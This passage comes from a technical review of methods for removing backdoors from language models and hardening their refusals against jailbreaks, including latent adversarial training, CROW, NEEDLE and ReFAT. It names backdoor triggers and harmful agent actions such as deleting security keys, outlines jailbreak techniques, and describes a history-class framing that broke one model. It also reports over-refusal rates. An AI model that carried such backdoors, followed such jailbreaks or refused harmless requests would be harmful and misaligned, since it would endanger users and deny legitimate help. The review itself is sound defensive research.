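| ResNet-50 | Natural-feature triggers | 1.5% greater |
| DeBERTa | Adversarial text written by people | 1.1% greater |
| DeBERTa | Backdoors | 1.0% greater |
| Llama-2, Anthropic data | Backdoors | LAT better |
| Llama-2, BeaverTails | Backdoors | AT better |

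The 68% compares two improvements in area. It does not mean that LAT removed 68% of the backdoors, or that triggers worked 68% less often. The gain on natural features may be much smaller because ordinary photographs contain these features. Clean training data will therefore include them alongside correct labels, so any kind of fine-tuning has a chance to correct the association. An artificial patch never appears in clean data, so the perturbations can improve more on ordinary fine-tuning.

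The gains in text classification are too small to be strong evidence. Casper and colleagues scored the classifier by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen injurious example above a randomly chosen harmless one. The backdoors consist of four sentences of each kind, which makes 16 pairs, so ordering one more pair correctly raises the score by 6.25 percentage points. A 1% difference in ROC-AUC is small by comparison. LAT also did best only in the middle of the frontier on this task, where clean performance and robustness are most evenly balanced.

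The held-out image attacks tested a different kind of unfamiliar failure. The researchers took a benchmark of 20 attacks and dropped the two most like those used in training. Most AT checkpoints were more vulnerable to the remaining 18 than the model had been before the training. The benchmark's creators had found that AT could help against their attacks, and some runs here showed the same, but robustness to one kind of perturbation clearly did not guarantee robustness to others. Every checkpoint on the frontier for this test came from LAT, as was the case for both kinds of image backdoor.

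The results on Llama-2 are the most relevant to language models and the least reassuring. Both experiments used the same eight backdoors, yet LAT beat AT on one dataset and lost to it on the other. Some runs in these experiments also strengthened the backdoor. On BeaverTails, LAT did better than AT at making the model forget harmful text in general, but this did not predict how well it removed the backdoors. Casper and colleagues also measured removal indirectly, using the model's loss on each nonsensical sentence. A higher loss means the sentence has become less likely, but it can still be the model's most probable response.

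The frontiers also overstate how well every method works, because they include only the checkpoints that performed best when the researchers tested them with the triggers. The researchers also chose the layer using a sweep that took robustness into account. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could not choose checkpoints or a layer this way.

### Supplying examples of the bad output

In July 2024 Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version of the attack. They took five backdoored language models from a competition in which teams had searched for hidden triggers. The organizers had used reinforcement learning to make each model answer harmful requests whenever a particular keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a developer would know roughly what the bad behavior looked like but not what triggered it. They took their harmful examples from Anthropic's public dataset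 of paired responses rather than sampling them from the triggered models, so this was an unseen-input test.

They compared DPO, the preference-training method described above, with and without LAT. Let c be the harmless response to a prompt and r the harmful one. P is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy gives it. The DPO loss is:

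−log σ(βm), where m = log(P(c)/P₀(c)) − log(P(r)/P₀(r))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the margin m. With LAT, the attack works on the same loss with c and r swapped, and its perturbation affects P but not P₀.

DPO might need this help because its gradient carries a factor of σ(−βm), which shrinks as the model learns to prefer the harmless response. At βm = 4 the factor is about 0.018, so an example the model already handles well barely changes the weights. If a perturbation reverses the preference and brings βm to −4, the factor rises to about 0.982, roughly 55 times as large. A backdoored model behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so ordinary DPO soon runs out of examples that change the weights much, while the attack keeps producing new ones.

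Training ran for 1,024 steps with a batch size of 16, alongside unperturbed DPO on a set of helpful responses. A reward model from the competition then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The first three columns of figures are scores with the trigger present, and the last is the score without it.

| Trigger | Before | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | After DPO with LAT, no trigger |
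|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on approximate triggers reconstructed by one competition team, to imitate a developer whose search for the trigger had partly succeeded. With these approximate triggers, the CalatheaOrnata model scored −12.74 after DPO alone and 2.43 after DPO with LAT. On the other four models, approximate triggers raised the scores after LAT by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

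They judged that LAT had succeeded on all five models, but the last two columns of the table support a more cautious conclusion. If training had removed a backdoor entirely, adding the trigger should make little difference to the score. For ILoveAppleJuice, the gap between the scores with and without the trigger fell from 7.95 to 3.95, so about half of it remained. The other three gaps in the table are between 1.1 and 1.7 points. Part of these gaps may come from the effect of an odd string in the prompt on the reward model's scores. Comparing them with scores from a model that never had a backdoor would help to test this.

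The side effects were mostly small. DPO with LAT scored about one point lower than DPO alone on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The exception was GlobalWarmingIsReal! with approximate triggers, where the score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

Sheshadri et al. (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) suggested that LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. Good evidence supports part of this claim. DPO alone, trained on the same harmful text, mostly failed to remove the backdoors, so the improvement came from the perturbations and not just from the examples of harmful answers. Those examples also did not have to match what the backdoored models would say.

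But the problem in *Sleeper Agents* includes not knowing what the hidden behavior is. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular behavior can't target the attack and would have to use untargeted LAT, which had inconsistent results on Llama-2. The five models also differ from the original ones in that they had fewer than 10 billion parameters, responded to fixed keywords and lacked the training on deceptive reasoning that helped the original backdoors persist. The result shows that targeted LAT can suppress a known kind of behavior whose trigger is unknown. This is useful, but removing an unknown behavior is harder and remains an open problem.

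### Looking for a perturbation that all prompts share

The attack in LAT finds a separate perturbation for every prompt. A real trigger is less flexible because the same few tokens have to work across different prompts. Zeng and colleagues built this constraint into BEEAR, a backdoor defense they published in 2024. BEEAR searches for a single change to the model's internal embeddings that produces unwanted responses across many prompts, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite that change. It repeats both steps so that each search runs on the updated model. Sheshadri and colleagues described this as targeted LAT for backdoor removal, and proposed universal attacks as a direction for their own work. They speculated that a shared perturbation would be easier to interpret and more likely to target the main mechanism behind a bad output.

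Later measurements give some support to the assumption behind a shared perturbation. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared average activations with and without the trigger in two small models and found that one direction at each layer captured most of a backdoor's effect. A search limited to shared perturbations should be more likely to find such a direction than one that can fit a separate perturbation to each prompt.

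BEEAR does not need the trigger, but it needs a way to recognize the unwanted response and a safe response to replace it, so it suits the same situation as targeted LAT. In a review of defenses of this kind, Kim and colleagues note that their effectiveness at removing a backdoor varies with the model, the attack and how the defender intervenes.

### Penalizing abrupt changes between layers

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) combines a perturbation with a representation penalty and needs no examples of the bad output. In a clean model, the activation vector at one layer points in nearly the same direction as the vector at the layer before. The researchers had noticed that triggered prompts reduced this similarity in a backdoored Llama-2 model, especially in the early and middle layers.

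The method penalizes such breaks. For the activation h at layer l and token t, the penalty is:

1 − cos(hₗ,ₜ, hₗ₋₁,ₜ)

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. CROW averages it over all tokens and layers to get a penalty. On each batch of clean text, CROW computes the gradient of this penalty with respect to the token embeddings and moves every number in the embeddings by ε in the direction that increases the penalty. It then runs the model on the altered embeddings and updates the weights to reduce the sum of the usual loss on the unaltered text and α times the new penalty.

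Min and colleagues recommend ε = 0.1, which is not comparable with the LAT bounds given earlier. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, changing each by 0.1 produces a perturbation vector of length 6.4.

The theoretical argument is that a trigger begins as a small disturbance and grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large. Layers that change their input very little should stop this growth. The argument has a gap, because a function can stay close to its input and still magnify small differences. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never moves x by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11. Closeness does limit how much each layer can add to a disturbance, but only on inputs where the closeness holds. Training enforces it on clean prompts with perturbed embeddings, so whether it extends to the trigger has to be tested.

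CROW usually worked in the first experiments. The researchers poisoned 500 instructions in the training data of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They installed two types of backdoor, one that steered the sentiment of responses and one that made the model refuse, using five kinds of attack for each. They then ran CROW on 100 clean examples, which took less than four minutes on one GPU. Depending on the model and task, the average attack success rate was between 10% and 78% after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, and between 0.5% and 7% after CROW. On two CodeLlama models with a backdoor that inserted a line of code, CROW reduced the success rate from 63% to 0.9% and from 73% to 3%.

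Helpfulness, which a GPT model scored from 0 to 10, changed less consistently. For the models that refused when triggered, it fell from 4.39 to 4.19 on the smaller Llama and from 5.18 to 4.54 on Mistral. The sentiment backdoors had already made the models' ordinary responses worse, and CROW improved those scores, but less than plain fine-tuning did. On the smaller Llama, the average rose from 2.51 to 3.77 with CROW and to 5.27 with fine-tuning.

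CROW would be hard to tune without the trigger. With the original setting of α, a refusal backdoor on the smaller Llama model still worked 19.63% of the time. Raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. The researchers could see that the first setting was too weak because they had the trigger. A developer without it would see only that a larger α makes the model less helpful. On CodeLlama, helpfulness fell from 3.95 at α = 5.5 to 3.23 at α = 11. Min and colleagues also have not tested CROW against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor to keep its activations smooth.

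Kim and colleagues tested CROW again in 2026 on two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each had six backdoors, made by combining two kinds of trigger with three behaviors: insulting the user, refusing, and inserting a secret key into code. On Gemma, CROW cut the backdoors' average success rate from 99.5% to 5%, but the model lost 14.8% of its original capability and its rate of harmful responses rose by almost 20 percentage points. On Qwen, the average success rate was still 63%, hardly better than the 65% after ordinary fine-tuning, and results varied widely between backdoors, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Different settings might improve these figures, but choosing them would raise the same difficulty as before.

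### Installing a second backdoor to displace the first

Another approach relies on the fact that fine-tuning tends to disturb what a model learned earlier. A developer installs a new backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues studied this procedure on Qwen3-8B, working as an agent that carries out tasks by calling software tools.

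The backdoors' triggers were a location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style of writing. The responses were harmful actions such as deleting a directory of security keys, transferring money, or sending a file to an outsider. In these experiments, the defender's corrective training could not include the original backdoor's trigger or response, so it was tested on unseen behavior. However, the defender's own backdoor involved the same broad kind of misconduct.

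Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. When it did not, the most common outcome was rerouting, in which the old trigger set off the new action. In the other cases, the old backdoor survived, either intact or weakened. A developer who stopped at this step would therefore have a model with one known backdoor and, in nearly half of cases, another trigger that still sets off something harmful.

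The model was then trained on prompts containing the known trigger, paired with examples of good behavior. In one version, the examples showed the model carrying out the user's task. After this training, the success rate of the original, unknown backdoor was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other version, the examples showed the model saying it had noticed the trigger, declining the harmful action and continuing with the task. The success rate was then below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

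This is a better result than pirate training had in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, where the backdoor came back when the models learned to talk normally again. The difference may be that, to undo the substitute behavior, the pirate models only relearned ordinary speech, while the agents practiced behaving well when a trigger was present, which is closer to what removing the hidden backdoor requires.

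Huang and colleagues found that the original action never survived the first step when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. It either disappeared or was replaced by the new one. The design of the experiment may explain this. When a backdoored model detected its trigger, it always produced a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. Backdoors of the same type shared a phrase, so the defender's training attached a new action to the same words that had led to the old one. A real attacker's model might not produce such a phrase, and if it did, the defender would not know what the phrase was.

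An attacker can also make displacement harder by installing several backdoors together. With two to four in the same model, a new backdoor erased each of the old ones only about 36% of the time. Training the model to ignore the new trigger still brought the old backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In tests where the defender instead knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, the other backdoors fell below 5% in 52 of 60 results.

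The model may still detect a trigger that it no longer acts on. The version that announced the known trigger still did so every time but almost never carried out the action. Huang and colleagues also examined one model that had stopped responding to its original trigger, projecting the activations at each layer onto the vocabulary. At some intermediate layers, words related to that trigger were among the ten most strongly promoted. All their experiments used a single model and a single set of agent tasks, so the success rates could be quite different for other models or tasks.

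### Editing the weights once the trigger is known

If a search recovers the trigger, a developer can target the backdoor much more precisely. Kim and colleagues do this with NEEDLE, a method that requires no gradient training. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, average the activations over the responses, and subtract one average from the other. After some adjustment, this gives a unit vector b at each layer, called the backdoor direction. Removing everything the layer writes along b should give later layers similar inputs for triggered and ordinary prompts.

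The complication is that b overlaps with the directions that models use to refuse harmful requests. Deleting it outright from one Gemma model removed most of the backdoor but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix R, and finds the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − RRᵀb

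It then changes each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The new matrix writes nothing along b, and what it writes along the refusal directions is the same as before.

In a two-dimensional example, let refusal be the direction (1, 0) and the backdoor be b = (0.6, 0.8). The part of b perpendicular to refusal is then u = (0, 0.8). Suppose a layer writes the vector (1, 2), which has a component of 2.2 along b. The edit moves it along u to (1, −0.75), whose component along b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and whose refusal component is still 1. The edit has to be larger when the backdoor is closer to refusal. With b = (0.96, 0.28), the same vector would have to become (1, −3.43).

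Edits to early layers also change the inputs to later layers, so NEEDLE works upward through the network, recomputing the activations as it goes and correcting any drift along the refusal directions. On the Gemma model, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points instead of 14 when NEEDLE kept all four refusal directions and made these corrections.

The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A negative capability loss means the model improved. BD-VAX plants its own backdoors in copies of the model and compares their weights to decide which components to suppress.

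| Defense | Trigger known? | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in each prompt | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
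| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Knowing the trigger was not enough. Fine-tuning on good responses to triggered prompts nearly eliminated the insults and refusals, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. These backdoors acted only on requests for code, while the training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The model had probably seen too few triggered requests for code, which is a smaller version of the problem of unsampled behavior. NEEDLE reduced the success of the code backdoors to zero, but Kim and colleagues had used coding prompts to estimate the direction for them.

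NEEDLE did worst on the backdoors that made a model refuse, which still worked up to 6.5% of the time on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen after the edit. Refusal overlapped heavily with the behavior that NEEDLE is meant to preserve. NEEDLE also depends on another method finding the right trigger first, and other inputs may still trigger the same behavior after the edit.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must have | Test | Outcome |
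|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | Clean data | Unseen behavior | Clear gain over AT on image patches, little on natural features or text classification, mixed on Llama-2 |
| Targeted LAT with DPO | Examples of harmful and harmless responses | Unseen input | Large improvement on five keyword backdoors, with about half of the trigger's effect left in one |
| BEEAR | A way to recognize unwanted responses, and safe replacements | Unseen input | Varies with the model and attack, according to Kim and colleagues |
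| CROW | About 100 clean examples | Unseen behavior | Passed in the original tests; later removed most backdoors on Gemma at a high cost and failed on many on Qwen |
| Installing and unlearning a second backdoor | A backdoor of the developer's own | Unseen behavior | About 56% erased by the first step; success below 5% in 35 of 40 runs after the second |
| NEEDLE | The trigger, plus refusals of and compliant answers to harmful prompts | Neither, since the trigger is known | Average success of 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen |

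## Making refusals hold against jailbreaks absent from training

Someone defending a model against jailbreaks knows more than someone looking for a backdoor, because the bad output is familiar (a helpful answer to a harmful request) and the model has usually had some training to refuse. But people keep inventing new jailbreaks, so no training set can contain the wording of every attack. Targeted LAT suits this situation because harmful answers are easy to generate.

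### Adding LAT to refusal training

Sheshadri and colleagues built a dataset of triples, each with a harmful request, an answer that complies and a refusal. They used Mistral-7B to generate new requests modeled on AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful instructions, then grouped the requests by meaning and kept one from each group for variety. They generated the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral tuned to be helpful, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat.

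The researchers compared plain refusal training with a version that also perturbs the token embeddings, and with one that adds LAT at four deeper layers. They then tried six attacks:

- asking directly, with no disguise;
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works;
- prefilling the start of the model's answer;
- AutoPrompt, an early method of searching for tokens with gradients;
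- GCG, the later and stronger search of that kind;
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, combined here with GCG.

Training included harmful answers but no jailbreak prompts, so this tested the models on unseen inputs. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Those for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
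|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request succeeds | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt succeeds | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG succeeds | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Complies with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training accounted for most of the drop in success rates for four of the five disguised attacks, but PAIR succeeded more often after it than before. Adding the perturbations lowered PAIR's success rate too. The table doesn't show how much of this came from LAT, because it has no version with embedding perturbations alone. The researchers did run that version on Llama-2-7B-chat, where it held the success rate to 3.0% for PAIR, 4.3% for prefilling and 1.9% for GCG. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness there,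 but it could lower these rates by only a few more percentage points. The full method also matched or beat R2D2, which requires far more compute, on all but one measure.

The success rates depend heavily on the grader. The figures above come from an automated grader based on GPT-4o. After reading some of the outputs, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful may not have been, so the true rates may be lower. A second grader, from the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, counted far more attacks as successful. For the original Llama-3 model, it gave PAIR a success rate of 54.0% instead of 8.9%, and GCG 59.6% instead of 19.7%. Comparisons between methods were similar with both graders, but success rates from papers that used different graders are hardly comparable.

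The researchers also attacked the trained Llama-3 model by hand and found it relatively hard to jailbreak, but they did succeed. In one prompt that worked, the user mentions studying twentieth-century history at school, asks about the history of an improvised weapon that came up in class, and then asks how people make one. Writing this prompt requires no optimization or access to the model's internals.

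### Perturbing only the embeddings

The embedding attack used in these experiments comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which presents continuous adversarial training (CAT). CAT resembles targeted LAT, but its search changes only the vectors for the prompt's tokens. The search takes ten steps, and the changes are limited to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. One weight update took 3.2 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

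A suffix attack such as GCG adds new tokens, while CAT slightly perturbs the existing ones, so training with CAT might not protect a model against suffix attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. CAT improved average robustness on all of them, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning the Gemma model on the same kind of data without perturbations didn't make it more robust, so the refusal examples alone don't explain the improvement.

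They also compared the loss under embedding attacks with the loss under GCG across several trained models and found a correlation of 0.99. If that held generally, a developer could use embedding attacks to predict resistance to GCG, which takes more compute. But the p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would give with four data points, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

CAT needs ordinary conversations in its training data, or the model may learn to refuse everything. A second version, CAPO, does without them. It takes the margin m from DPO, here between the refusal and the harmful answer, and uses this loss:

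(m − 1/(2β))²

The loss is lowest when m equals 1/(2β), which is 2 when β = 0.25. Because the loss rises again above that target, training doesn't keep pushing the model further toward refusal. After CAPO training, Phi-3-mini resisted every attack from GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which creates new jailbreaks by recombining old ones. However, the test used 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

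Both versions rely on the harmful training examples being varied enough, but nearly all of these requests were commands that began with phrases such as "Tell me". When Xhonneux and colleagues conversed with the trained models, they found that the models often refused requests in that style but accepted the same requests when they were worded politely. In these cases, the models had learned to react to grammar instead of harm. The R2D2 model had the same problem. It refused to tell a story when ordered to but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely.

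Standard capability tests can miss this. MMLU is usually run without the chat template, the markup that shows a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. A model that refuses most requests in chat format may therefore still score well on MMLU, so preserved MMLU scores, including the ones above, are weak evidence that a model remains useful in conversation.

Later methods combine continuous attacks with token-level attacks, which take more compute. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 method MixAT adds some token-level attacks to the continuous ones, yet its running time stays close to CAT's.

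### Removing the refusal direction instead of searching

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, dropped the inner search altogether. They built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues, also from 2024, that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To find it at a given layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. If r is the resulting vector scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives:

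h′ = h − r(r·h)

If r is (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). This removes the model's clearest internal sign that the request is harmful and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

ReFAT rests on the idea that jailbreak prompts suppress the model's refusal direction. Yu and colleagues took successful attacks of four kinds, including GCG, PAIR and jailbreaks written by people, and measured how each kind moved the activations. On average, all four moved them roughly opposite to the refusal direction. They then ran the same jailbreaks while holding the activation along that direction at its usual level for harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working, which is good evidence that they relied on suppressing the direction.

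Their evidence that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation is weaker. They compared this direction with 99 random ones and found that it did nearly the most damage when taken from the last few layers. But random directions are a weak baseline in a space with thousands of dimensions. A gradient search like the one LAT uses would have been a harder test.

During training, ReFAT removes the direction on a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change. This adds about half a forward pass per step and no backward passes. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three graders. The LAT column is for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which was trained on different data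 from the other models.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request succeeds | 10.4% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| GCG succeeds | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR succeeds | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction succeeds | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
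| Forward/backward passes | – | 1/1 | 11/11 | 11/11 | 1.5/1 |

LAT did best against GCG and direct requests, and ReFAT did best against PAIR. ReFAT's large lead in the fourth row is less impressive because ReFAT trained on that attack. The row also shows that LAT left the model quite dependent on the refusal direction, since removing that direction still produced harmful answers 45% of the time.

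ReFAT takes little compute because it relies on a prior assumption about how attacks work, so it does not prepare the model for attacks that work differently. Yu and colleagues found GCG prompts that still broke the trained Llama model, often by pushing it to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in a colloquial variety of English. They had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and suggest using a more varied set. LAT's search does not require a direction calculated in advance, but it takes about ten times as many passes.

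### Training on personality statements

All the methods so far train on harmful requests, but two papers from 2026 use LAT without any. The first, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, May 2026), trained on 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The desired response was "I agree with this statement" for the 45 that described traits such as cooperativeness and following rules, and "I do not agree with this statement" for the 21 that described traits such as malice and sycophancy. The attack in LAT pushed the model toward the opposite response.

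They then tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench. In the table below, LPA stands for latent personality alignment, and TAP is an attack related to PAIR that explores several rewrites at once. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems, and clean accuracy measures how well the model handles harmless prompts.

| Measure | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, LAT | Llama 3, LPA | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, LAT | Llama 2, LPA |
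|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request succeeds | 17% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| GCG succeeds | 27% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| PAIR succeeds | 25% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 11% |
| TAP succeeds | 26% | 6% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 92% | 99% | 78% | 13% | 79% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 24.4% | 7.7% | 24.3% |

On Llama 3, using 66 statements about personality gave nearly the same protection as using thousands of harmful requests, and the model kept most of its arithmetic ability. The statements also reduced the average rate of bad responses on six other collections of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%. They had very little effect on Llama 2. A more aggressive version cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to 16%, but clean accuracy fell to 60%.

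The second paper, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, appeared in July and changed the training method. It trains the model to disagree with 66 negative statements, such as "I insult people", without harmless data or a KL penalty. A run takes minutes on one GPU. After 30 steps on Qwen3-8B, attack success rates were at or near zero for direct requests and most of five jailbreak methods, with little change on standard capability tests. Attacking the middle layers worked much better than attacking only the embeddings or the last layers.

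The most informative results are for Mistral-7B, which had much weaker safety training. With the same settings and only eight steps, success rates changed as follows.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 33% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 81% | 1% |

MMLU stayed at 61%, while accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 68% to 59%.

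### A new behavior or an old refusal?

This is an unseen-behavior test by the definitions used here, because the training included neither harmful requests nor answers to them, although the statements about insulting people or taking advantage of them do describe mild harms. A bigger problem is that every model had already learned to refuse some harmful requests. The personality training may have taught the models something that extends to harm in general, or it may only have made their existing refusals easier to trigger.

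The second explanation could have worked through the training prompt, which told the model it could decline to answer and gave it a sentence for doing so. The July researchers removed this sentence and trained again. Direct requests then succeeded 4% of the time, about the same as before, so the sentence was not responsible. This result leaves open whether practice in disagreeing strengthens refusal without such a hint.

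The ablations give mixed evidence about whether the content of the statements matters. In the May experiments, reversing the labels, so that the model learned to endorse the bad traits and reject the good ones, raised TAP's success rate against Llama 3 from 26% to 38%. In the July experiments on Qwen, models trained with reversed labels, shuffled labels or statements about unrelated traits all eventually reached low attack success, but lost much of their general ability. A model that can no longer answer questions well will also give fewer useful answers to harmful ones, so a low success rate alone is weak evidence of what the model learned. Once direct requests succeeded no more than 5% of the time, the version trained on negative statements kept at least 19% more of its score on a short form of MMLU than any alternative, which is better evidence for the method.

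Mistral's large improvement shows that the method doesn't require strong safety training to begin with. But before the method was applied, jailbreaks and direct requests worked about equally often, and afterward every jailbreak worked less often than direct requests did. If the model had mainly become better at recognizing harm, direct requests should have been the easiest to refuse. Some of the improvement may instead come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer prompts that look unusual.

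Llama 2 already refused 97% of direct requests, yet the gentler version of the training barely improved its resistance to jailbreaks. This result also doesn't fit the simple explanation that the training reactivates existing refusal behavior.

On balance, the experiments show that LAT can make refusals more robust without using harmful examples, but not that it can create a refusal where none existed. The most direct test would be to repeat the training on a model that has never learned to refuse. Another test, proposed in the July paper, is to compare the direction the model uses to disagree with the one it uses to refuse. If the two largely coincide, reactivation becomes the likelier explanation.

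### How LAT compares in 2026

When other papers use LAT as a baseline, it still gives strong protection, but it seems to reduce the model's usefulness more than it did in the original experiments. The Llama 2 results above are the extreme case. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their version of this model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests and scored 0.59 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 13% and a first-turn MT-Bench score of 0.24. The two teams used different harmless prompts, and perhaps different training runs, but a gap this large suggests that LAT can go badly wrong when someone else sets it up, or that the baseline was poorly tuned.

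Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the clearest drawback, though its measured rate depends on the test. The LAT model that Yu and colleagues examined complied with 98% of prompts from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound risky. OR-Bench-Hard is tougher because it consists of 1,000 harmless prompts that widely used models tend to refuse. In the July personality paper, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of these prompts, the version with personality training 66%, and the version with LAT 99%. Le and colleagues had found a much smaller difference on the same test, with refusal rates of 97.3% for their method and 99.6% for LAT, so personality training does not reliably avoid over-refusal.

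A benchmark average that leaves out refusals does not reflect over-refusal. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), which also uses LAT as a baseline, calculates utility by subtracting the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench from the average of three capability scores. A model that refuses 99% of the harmless prompts would therefore score only 1 out of 100, even with perfect capability scores.

The July comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers stopped LAT as soon as its capability scores began to fall, which they acknowledge left it more vulnerable than in the original paper. They also say that LAT's training data came from HarmBench, the benchmark used for testing, which would have given it an advantage. But Sheshadri and colleagues describe data modeled on AdvBench, so it is unclear whether LAT had that advantage or how large it was.

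Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, to find features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and then shifts those features back while the model runs. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against thirteen attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT was about as safe as their method but reduced utility considerably more. On the two Gemma models and Qwen-2.5-7B, LAT reached a level of safety that their method could not. The comparison is uneven because LAT had about twice as much training data.

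*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) argues that LAT's attacks produce too narrow a range of bad behavior because each one pushes the model toward a harmful answer already in the dataset. It proposes an attack that needs no such answer, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. Untargeted LAT also used no harmful answers, and in the 2024 experiments it was much weaker against prefilling and GCG, so it would make sense for independent tests to start with those two attacks.

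## Penalizing or blocking harmful internal representations

LAT searches for activations that make a model fail. Other methods instead run example text through the model, record the activations that accompany harmful behavior, and train the model away from them. This usually takes less compute than LAT. Because the recorded activations come from real text, it also avoids the objection that training defends against activations no input can produce. However, it covers only activations that resemble those recorded from the examples.

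### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that a harmful answer depends on much the same internal states whatever prompt leads to it, so disrupting those states requires examples of harmful answers, but not of the attacks that elicit them. Their main method is called representation rerouting.

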